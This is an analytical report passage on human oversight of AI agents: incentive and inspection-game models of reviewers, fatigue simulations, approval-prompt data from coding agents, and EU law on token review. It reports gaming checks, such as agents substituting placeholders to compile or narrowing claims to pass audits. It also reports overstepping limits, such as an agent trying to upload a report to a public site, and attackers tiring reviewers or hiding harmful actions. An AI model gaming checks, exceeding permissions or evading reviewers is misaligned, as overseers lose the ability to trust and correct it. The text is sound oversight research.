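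Penalties for delay raise the cost of reading. If each second of delay costs the reviewer another cent, reading a ruling costs her $5.40, and she will read only if more than 6% of rulings are wrong. A quota has a similar effect, because six minutes on one ruling use up the time for 20 rulings at 18 seconds each. Under scores like those Cigna gave its doctors, taking the time to read worsens her rating. If managers count rejections against a reviewer, B can fall to zero or below, and she will not read however much time she has.

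Some experimental evidence supports this account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. The guide also objects to telling reviewers to be more careful, because this "treats attention as a personality trait". Such an instruction affects the condition only if it changes what the reviewer gains or loses.

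But B can include pride in the work or concern for the person affected, which may be why Debby Day kept reading at Cigna. The condition also depends on what the reviewer believes the error rate is. A reviewer who thinks the agents are wrong 1% of the time will stop reading even if the true rate has risen to 5%.

### When not reading is the right choice

Quick approval is sensible if errors are rare and do little harm. In 1986, the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a simple rule for when factories should inspect items, which Baudin (2017) sets out as a formula. A factory should inspect every item if the share that is defective is greater than the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share is lower, inspection costs more than it saves.

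At $30 an hour, six minutes of a reviewer's time costs the marketplace $3. If a typical wrong ruling costs a buyer or seller $40 and reading catches 90% of errors, reading pays for itself only when at least 8.3% of rulings are wrong ($3 ÷ (0.9 × $40)). With 3% wrong, reading all 6,000 rulings a day would cost $18,000 and prevent $6,480 of harm. The marketplace would do better to approve the rulings unread and spend some of the savings on refunds.

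If a wrong ruling costs someone $500, perhaps because it closes a seller's shop for a week, the error rate at which reading becomes worthwhile falls to 0.67%, and reading everything prevents $81,000 of harm a day. But each reviewer still stops reading when the error rate drops below 2%, because her own reward for a catch is only $100. So when the error rate is between 0.67% and 2%, reviewers don't read, even though buyers and sellers would benefit if they did.

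Deming's rule assumes a known and steady error rate, so someone must keep checking a sample to detect whether the agents have got worse. An average can also hide a few disastrous rulings among thousands of trivial ones. Where the rule favours approving cases unread, that is a reason to drop the sign-off or describe it honestly, but it does not justify telling a seller that a person considered the case.

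### Authority

Even a reviewer who wants good rulings may leave the decision to whoever prepared it. Aghion and Tirole model a principal who has nominal authority and a subordinate who proposes projects. Both can make an effort to find out which project is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Her preferred project is worth V to her. His preferred project is worth α × V to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Learning costs her C(E), which rises faster and faster as E approaches certainty. Her expected payoff is:

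E × V + (1 − E) × e × α × V − C(E)

If she learns the facts, she chooses her preferred project and gets V. If only he learns them, she approves his proposal and gets α × V on average. If neither does, nothing happens. She should keep investigating until the benefit of a little more knowledge equals its cost:

(1 − α × e) × V = C′(E)

C′(E) is the extra cost of raising E slightly. The left side is the difference between V and what she could expect from approving blindly.

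Suppose V is $100 and learning costs 50 × E² dollars, so that C′(E) is 100 × E. The supervisor learns the facts in 60% of cases if her subordinate knows them 80% of the time and shares half her interests (e = 0.8, α = 0.5). She learns them in only 10% if he always knows them and nearly always agrees with her (e = 1, α = 0.9). In the other 90%, he effectively decides, although she could overrule him at any time. Her trust is justified in the model because she knows α. A marketplace that overestimates how well its agents' rulings match its policy would give them just as much authority without that justification.

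Overload has the same effect. If the principal oversees 20 subordinates of the first kind and her cost depends on her total effort, her chance of learning the facts in each case falls from 60% to 3%, assuming the subordinates behave as before. In the full model they work harder, because a subordinate whose principal rarely overrules him has more reason to find a good project. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm of the best size always keeps its principal somewhat overloaded, since this makes her promise not to interfere credible.

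That benefit probably doesn't carry over to the marketplace. An AI agent does not become more diligent because a person overrules it less often, unless its training or its developer's contract rewards approved rulings. Overload would therefore harm the marketplace without increasing the agent's initiative.

Urgency also shifts authority. In another version of the model, the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal, and the proposal loses value with each hour of delay. Ignoring interest, she should approve immediately if α ÷ (1 − α) is greater than h × T, where h is the initial rate per hour at which investigation uncovers the facts and T is the number of hours the decision is useful.

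Take a dispute over a concert ticket. If α is 0.9, the left side is 9. If reading takes six minutes on average, h is 10 per hour. If the concert starts in half an hour, h × T is 5, which is less than 9, so the reviewer should approve without looking. If it starts in 24 hours, h × T is 240, which is more than 9, so she should investigate.

Adding more reviewers can make each one less careful. In the 60% example, suppose two principals share the $100 equally and investigate separately. Each has less reason to investigate, because each gains only $50 and the other may already have done the work. Each learns the facts in 23% of cases, and the chance that at least one does is 41%. Aghion and Tirole note that the result can reverse if extra effort becomes very difficult beyond a certain point, because two people then share work that neither could do alone.

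In this model, an uninformed principal approves because even a project she would not have chosen is no worse for her than doing nothing. That assumption may fail for rulings, because wrong ones do harm. But when 97% of rulings are right, refusing everything unread is better than approving everything unread only if a wrong ruling does more than 32 times as much harm as a right one does good. A reviewer without time to read will therefore usually have good reason to approve.

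### Proposers who gain from bad rulings

So far the errors have been honest mistakes. Suppose instead that a vendor supplies the agents and can save money by letting them skip the evidence. It gains g from each unsound ruling that passes and loses F for each one that a reviewer catches. If reviewers read a randomly chosen share y of rulings and always spot an unsound one, the vendor's expected gain from submitting it is:

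(1 − y) × g − y × F

The vendor's average profit on an unsound ruling is zero or less only if y, the share of rulings read, is at least g ÷ (g + F). With g = $1 and F = $9, the reviewers must read at least 10% of rulings. The original five can read only 5%, which leaves the vendor an average profit of 50 cents per unsound ruling. In this simple model, the vendor would make all 6,000 rulings unsound.

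If reviewers catch only 90% of the unsound rulings they read, the share they must read rises to 11.1%, or 667 rulings a day. Twelve reviewers could manage that, compared with the 100 needed to read everything. Alternatively, the marketplace could keep five reviewers and raise the penalty to just over $21. So a limited review can deter deliberate abuse if the vendor can't tell which rulings will be read, even though it would catch few honest mistakes.

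The reviewers have incentives too. By the earlier condition, a reviewer reads only if more than c × m ÷ (d × B) of the rulings are unsound, which is 2% in the example. Suppose all errors are now deliberate and there are enough reviewers. If the vendor cheats on more than 2% of rulings, the reviewers all read and cheating is no longer worthwhile. If it cheats on fewer, they stop reading and cheating becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is that 2% of rulings are unsound and reviewers read 11.1% of them all. Game theorists call this the inspection game.

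If the marketplace raises the penalty F from $9 to $99, the reading rate falls to 1.1%, but the vendor still cheats 2% of the time because that rate does not depend on F. Tsebelis (1990) concluded that under many conditions a harsher penalty has no effect on crime in equilibrium, because the police respond by enforcing less. To reduce cheating in this model, the marketplace must make reading cheaper or catching errors more rewarding. The exception is when there are too few reviewers. The vendor then cheats all the time, and a higher penalty can change that.

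*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) casts doubt on the paradox by modeling players who copy more successful peers instead of calculating their best move. In its simulations, high penalties did suppress crime, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from crime, while intermediate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely scarce, penalties stopped mattering, and crime took over if it started out rare, because rare crime makes inspection unprofitable. This suggests a risk for an office with few reviewers and a machine that starts out reliable, although a manager can order reviewers to resume reading.

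*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which fines did deter people from breaking the rules. It states that standard theory predicts this for the game used, so the paradox seems to depend on how a model sets up the payoffs.

The result also depends on each reviewer deciding for herself whether to read. If the marketplace announces that it will read a random 12% and enforces this, the vendor's best response is not to cheat. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call such a commitment leadership in *Inspection games*. The reviewers would then find almost no deliberate cheating and have little personal reason to keep reading, so management would have to make sure they did.

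*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with a few inspections to spread over a longer period. If reviewers can read one ruling in each group of 20, and the penalty for cheating is nine times the gain, their best plan is to read the first ruling with a probability of 1 in 29. If they have not used their reading, the probability rises to 1 in 19 when ten rulings remain and 1 in 11 when two remain, and they always read the last. Secrecy matters because a vendor who can see that the reviewers have used their reading can cheat freely for the rest of the group.

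Similar games can arise between AI systems. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to solve programming problems and another to check the solutions. They use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely. In their theoretical model, a stronger penalty for the solver weakens the checker's incentive to check, as in Tsebelis's argument. They therefore adjusted both models' rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming benchmarks by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

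*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tested random spot checks on an AI agent that submits proposals with supporting claims. Checking a few claims kept outcomes about as safe as checking all of them. But greater temptation did not always increase failed audits, because the agent could still seek approval with narrower claims that were harder to fault. A low rate of failed audits is therefore weak evidence that the proposals are sound.

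Deterrence works only on a proposer that can respond to it. If the agents misread a delivery record by accident, no penalty will prevent the mistake, and a reviewer who reads 12% of rulings will catch about 11% of such errors.

### Fatigue

The reviewers in these models are as alert at the end of the day as at the start. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. In the simulation, an AI agent proposes actions such as deleting files, and a software guard gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions below a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a person. The person's chance of judging an action correctly after ℓ reviews is:

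r(ℓ) = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)

In this model, a reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, where C is the number they can do before tiring. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 65th.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 proposed actions chosen to be difficult, 83 of which Turan labeled dangerous. Raising the threshold sends fewer actions to the person, who then tires less, but the guard lets through a greater number of dangerous actions.

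| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Share sent to the person in the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through in that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two thirds of actions. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. It also depends on the guard's scores identifying safe actions well enough. If the guard skipped a random 36% of actions, the formula with C at 25 implies that the person would catch about 41% of dangerous actions, compared with 48% when reviewing everything in random order.

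At the marketplace, each of the five reviewers handles 1,200 rulings a day, at 18 seconds each. Even with C at 50, a reviewer would reach the floor at the 90th ruling, 27 minutes into the day. The model assumes that an exhausted reviewer is still right 20% of the time, so she would catch about 25% of errors over the whole day. If the floor were zero, she would catch about 6%. In the model, accuracy depends only on the number of reviews completed, so spending six minutes on each instead of 18 seconds would make no difference, and neither would taking breaks.

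### Blame

Even when capacity and incentives make real review unlikely, an organisation may keep its reviewers because they can take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced its title phrase for a person who bears the responsibility for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator.

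One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, but early headlines blamed human error. Another is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

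The operators in these cases did make mistakes, but Elish argues that blame concentrated on them while designers and managers, who had at least as much control, attracted less attention. Blame does not always fall on operators. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The operators could not see the fault, and it had already been traced to the manufacturer, after months of inquiry, by the time the accidents became public.

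A reviewer with 18 seconds per ruling is in much the same position as the Uber driver. Her name is on the ruling, and she could in theory have stopped it, but she didn't because of a staffing plan that the seller never sees. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, not about legal liability. Aghion and Tirole mention a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of real authority, so that a superior with fewer activities to oversee bears more liability. On that view, a reviewer with 1,200 rulings a day would bear very little.

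An organisation can benefit from any of this without intending it. Suppose each wrong ruling costs the marketplace $50 in complaints and compensation if no person has signed it, but only $25 if someone has, because people are more willing to accept the ruling or to blame the reviewer. Suppose also that the buyer or seller loses $500 from each wrong ruling, and that reviewers with enough time read everything.

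| Per day | No review | Five reviewers who sign unread | 100 reviewers who read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay | $0 | $900 | $18,000 |
| Wrong rulings that take effect | 180 | 180 | 18 |
| Complaints and compensation | $9,000 | $4,500 | $450 |
| Total cost to the marketplace | $9,000 | $5,400 | $18,450 |
| Losses to buyers and sellers | $90,000 | $90,000 | $9,000 |

Nominal review prevents no errors, but it is the cheapest option for the marketplace. Full review would cost the marketplace $13,050 more and save buyers and sellers $81,000. Nominal review is cheapest only because complaints cost the marketplace less when a person has signed the decision. If complaints cost $50 either way, the $900 spent on the five reviewers would be wasted, and the marketplace would do without them.

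Removing the liability discount for signed rulings would not by itself lead to full review. The marketplace would pay for full review only if each wrong ruling cost it more than about $111. With the discount in place, an unsigned wrong ruling would have to cost more than about $211. A legal system that gives the discount whether or not reviewers had time to read must therefore impose nearly twice the liability to get the same amount of reading.

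## People approving the actions of AI agents

The marketplace's agents draft rulings and wait for a person's approval. Other AI agents act directly on a computer, editing files, running commands, sending emails and buying things. Many of them ask a person before each step, so a day's work can require dozens or even hundreds of approvals. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and sells a coding agent called Claude Code.

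### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder. The software that runs the agent shows her the command and waits for her to allow it, refuse it or tell the agent to do something else. To catch a mistake, she has to know what is in the folder, but the prompt may show only the folder's name. The agent's next step may bring up another prompt.

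Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes default settings that require approval for every file change and command, so users can't start a large task and walk away. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, is more selective. It asks for approval before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it is on a sensitive site such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

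The programmer can also approve many commands at once, before the agent has written them. If she clicks "don't ask again", the software saves a rule and stops prompting her about commands of that kind. The rule might cover only a program that tidies the layout of code, or it might cover anything written in the programming language Python. The broader rule permits almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or upload them. She can also switch the prompts off.

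### What users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Like any override rate, the 3% refusal rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, and notes that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But the two rates could differ even if users read every prompt, because people often reject a plan when they want something different, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with.

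The 97% also leaves out everything that users approved in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. A user with a broad rule could read every remaining prompt carefully and never see the most dangerous commands.

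Planted errors provide better evidence of rubber-stamping than approval rates do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, a feature in which a second AI model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

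| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. If the testers and auto mode had missed commands independently of each other, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, so they were even less useful as a second check than their overall catch rate suggests.

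Approval fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even early on, then, they approved about five out of six, unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, which starts out perfect and then tires. Some of the fall in refusals may also come from differences between people, because testers who reach 50 prompts may be those who click quickly.

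The testers had no code of their own to lose, so a programmer at work might be more careful. But dangerous commands are probably much rarer at work than the test's one per session, which would make them easier to miss. Anthropic designed the test and also sells the product that did better in it. The exact percentages may not hold in other settings, but a catch rate this low on clearly dangerous commands is strong evidence against relying on frequent prompts.

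Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm, and because users who chose different modes may have been doing different kinds of work.

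Auto mode also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, auto mode let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checking model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. A user who read the approval prompt could easily settle what she had meant. Anthropic concedes that for people who review every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

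### Neglect or selective supervision

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

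Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

A user who interrupts an agent more often after switching to automatic approval may still intervene less overall. Suppose a turn brings up ten prompts and she refuses each one with a probability of 3%. She will then refuse at least one in about 26% of turns. If she switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9% of turns, she intervenes less than before. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was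 slow, stuck or doing too much.

The users with 750 sessions may also have wanted more automation than other users from the start. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

People can reasonably intervene less as an agent improves. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. These questions help when the agent is unsure, but they don't catch errors it makes confidently.

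Some people do supervise selectively. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews another team's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each comment before it goes out. He has decided in advance where a mistake would matter most. But a company's promotional article is likely to feature careful customers, and usage logs can't show how common such customers are. To tell selective supervision from neglect, someone would have to plant errors and compare how many of them new and experienced users catch.

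### How developers share out their attention

Interviews show more fully what people do when they stop reading everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at work. Twelve used them daily, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because developers elsewhere had often signed confidentiality agreements and hesitated to take part.

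The developers began overseeing the agent before it did anything. They restricted what it could do, worked out a plan with it, watched parts of its work as it happened and reviewed the result. An approval prompt belongs to only one of these stages, so a developer who never reads prompts may still exercise some control, for example by keeping the agent away from the live database.

But the developers also took shortcuts. They found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The study cannot show how many errors these shortcuts let through, because it relies on what people said about their work. The participants were experienced and mostly worked at a well-resourced company, so less experienced users probably find overseeing agents harder.

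Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. In their account, the user must do her own work while following the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the results, which arrive faster than she can read them. Under that load she approves by habit, and people find it hard to switch from habit to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the project, which leaves her poorly prepared to notice or repair a serious mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

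Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also make the agents worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If that feedback includes approvals given without thought, training may reinforce behaviour that a careful person would have refused.

The planted-command experiment supports the claim about habit, but it can't test the loss of programming skill, because 50 prompts are far too few for anyone to lose it. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about skill loss largely on research into other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Their evidence about coding agents includes developers' own accounts and the Microsoft interviews, which Passi also helped to conduct, so the two papers are not fully independent. A convincing test would follow the same users for months and measure how many errors they catch with and without an agent's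 help.

### A million lines in eleven days

In the largest projects, even a skilled and attentive person cannot read everything. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that one engineer completed the work in 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude running at once. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

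The table shows how long it would take to read the code, assuming a careful reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day.

| | Original program | Change that Sumner merged |
|---|---|---|
| Total lines | 535,496 | 1,009,272 |
| Lines per day | about 49,000 | about 92,000 |
| Hours to read one day's lines | 120–240 | 230–460 |
| Full-time readers needed to keep up | 15–30 | 29–57 |

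The task was larger than the original program's size suggests, because the merged change added almost twice as many lines. (The count for the original leaves out comments, which may explain some of the difference.) Even without sleeping, Sumner could have read only about a tenth of the new code in those 11 days at the faster reading speed.

Tests mostly took the place of reading the code. Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old and the new version, so the same tests could run on either. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that the tests were actually running.

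Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They didn't see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were instructed to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read the guide the agents worked from, watched their output and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. He corrected the agents' instructions when they kept making the same mistake, such as replacing faulty functions with placeholders to make the program compile.

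Sumner then approved about a million lines with one click. This was a batch approval but not a rubber stamp, because he had a good chance of noticing errors in code he had not read. The tests still missed some errors, and by July Sumner knew of 19 that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. In one, a step that worked in the debug version disappeared from the release version. The new program also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

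The method worked because the old program defined what the new one should do. A program written from scratch has no such reference, and if an agent writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' repairs that pass the tests but do not work. So the developers who treated passing tests as a guarantee took a greater risk than Sumner, unless their tests were equally thorough and independent.

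### When many agents need one person

Bun's agents worked largely without approval prompts. If each action had needed approval, one reviewer could not have kept up. Suppose each agent sends 20 prompts an hour and a careful check takes one minute. Three agents would fill a reviewer's hour, and 64 would need 22 reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of systems with many agents. Once that happens, each additional prompt either waits or gets less attention.

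More reviewers would not solve the whole problem. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a system can fail because one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs. Each agent's action may then look reasonable to the person who approves it, and nobody sees that the actions are wrong in combination. Among 64 agents there are 2,016 pairs in which this could happen.

Delegation can also hide where an instruction came from. When a main agent gives part of a task to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of a user's request, so anyone who checks only the second agent will conclude that a person authorised the work. Anthropic says auto mode therefore checks the instruction at handover, while the user's original request is still visible, and checks the second agent's actions again when that agent reports back.

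A company that controls all the agents in a system can at least slow them down until its reviewers catch up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes this case from systems in which several organisations' agents interact under shared rules or on the open internet. No organisation can control the whole of such a system. A company that pauses its own agents for review may respond later than everyone else, which would put commercial pressure on it to stop pausing them.

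### Fewer prompts for more serious actions

Amazon has become a prominent critic of having people approve every action an AI agent takes. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports the interview, and *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes more of it.

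AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes sending every agent action to a person for approval as a bad practice that leads to fatigue and "rubber-stamp approvals". It also warns that sending none leaves the agent's autonomy without limits. It recommends pausing only high-risk operations and showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, its data and the possible consequences along with the action. For code written by AI, the AWS security blog likewise recommends human review "where judgment is needed, not everywhere".

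Brandwine proposes replacing constant approval with "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it was acting for, and that person remains responsible for what it does. This could become another moral crumple zone if the person has no control over the agent. The arrangement is fairer when they choose the agent's permissions, which gives them some control over the outcome.

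Hembree notes that Amazon sells services for running agents and gains if customers stop slowing the agents down with human review. But after an outage that lost it orders, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, according to Wharton. The two positions are compatible if Amazon reserves those reviews for changes that could do serious damage.

Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding tool Cursor, say that people stop reading approval requests carefully after seeing enough of them. In responses to a US government consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. These companies all benefit from agents that need less supervision, but their view of frequent prompts fits the experimental evidence. Researchers at Google DeepMind also expect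 attackers to tire reviewers deliberately, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

Developers and governments now commonly ask for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky an action is and whether it can be undone. The case for keeping an approval prompt is strongest when an action is both rare and irreversible. A user can usually restore a file that an agent changed by mistake, but a prompt is the last chance to prevent the harm from publishing confidential data. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped the upload and asked the user what to do, a question that takes seconds to answer.

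If people had to approve only irreversible actions, they would see few prompts. Anthropic estimated from nearly a million actions by its customers' agents that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, so the figure is approximate. If an agent took 10,000 actions, about 80 would be irreversible, and four of those might be harmful. Checking all 10,000 at a minute each would take 167 hours, and one action in 2,500 would be harmful. Checking only the irreversible ones would take 80 minutes, and one in 20 would be harmful. Research on rare targets suggests that people would catch more of the four harmful actions this way than by checking everything.

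This depends on software recognising irreversible actions, and any that it misclassifies will go ahead unseen. A reversible mistake can also do a lot of damage before anyone notices it. Nobody in Anthropic's experiment saw only serious prompts, so we can only infer that people would read them. Users did reject 39% of plans, which offers some support because it means they don't approve everything they see. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

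### Rulings that people ratify

An organisation could also have a panel of agents decide disputes or applications and ask people to approve the decisions, as the marketplace does with its rulings. The evidence on coding agents does not cover this arrangement directly, so we can only infer how it applies.

Ratifying rulings is probably harder than approving code. Sumner could rely on tests, but a ruling on a disputed delivery has no test suite. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents currently struggle most in fields where work can't be verified quickly, such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to check it. Somebody therefore has to open the evidence, whereas Anthropic's testers only had to notice a danger visible on the screen. Ratifiers may take more care than the testers did because a ruling affects a real person, but this would not give them more time.

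People might examine general rules more closely than individual rulings, much as Claude Code's users reject plans more often than commands. The marketplace could ask them to approve a rule such as "refund the buyer if the courier has no proof of delivery" before the agents apply it. Approving rules would give people real influence over policy, but it would not catch an agent that overlooks the proof of delivery in a case.

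Individual approval seems most worthwhile for rulings that are hard to undo. The marketplace can reverse a mistaken refund, but a seller whose shop it closes permanently may lose her customers for good. If 1,000 rulings a day include eight permanent closures, one person could spend most of an hour reviewing each one.

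## The European Union test for token review after the SCHUFA ruling

A seller in the European Union whose shop is permanently closed could ask whether a person really made that decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions about people made by machines alone, and European data protection authorities hold that a token human approval doesn't lift the restriction. It is much less clear how much a reviewer has to do before the decision counts as human. The EU's highest court addressed a closely related question in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, about a German credit score, but did not answer this one.

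### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated the article as a general prohibition, so an automated decision can break the law even if the person affected never complains.

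An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. It must then let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The article states these rights only for contracts and consent, but the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide them too.

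Article 22 does not apply when a human reviewer really makes the decision before it takes effect. Human review afterwards, at the affected person's request, is one of the safeguards that make a fully automated decision lawful.

Organisations therefore have a reason to claim that a person decided. If a bank employee's approval counts as a human decision, the bank needs no exception and does not have to give the applicant these safeguards or the explanation of the software's logic that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. If the approval is only a token, the bank must provide both and risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

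### What the authorities expect of a reviewer

The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251) in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

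The right to change a decision is only one of the guidelines' requirements, and an official must also be able to use that right in practice. An official who agrees with the software every time can still meet the requirements, provided she would have rejected a draft decision that the case file contradicted.

WP251 sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer can't consider all the relevant data in less time than it takes to read it. With 100 drafts a day, the housing official has time to read at most 60. By the authorities' test, the software alone decided the other 40 or more. An applicant who is refused can't tell whether the software alone decided her case, but the GDPR requires the organisation to be able to show that it follows the rules.

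The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018. They influence regulators but don't bind courts.

### A refused loan and a score of 85.96%

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks and other businesses estimates of how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but kept the details and their weighting secret as business information. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

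OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

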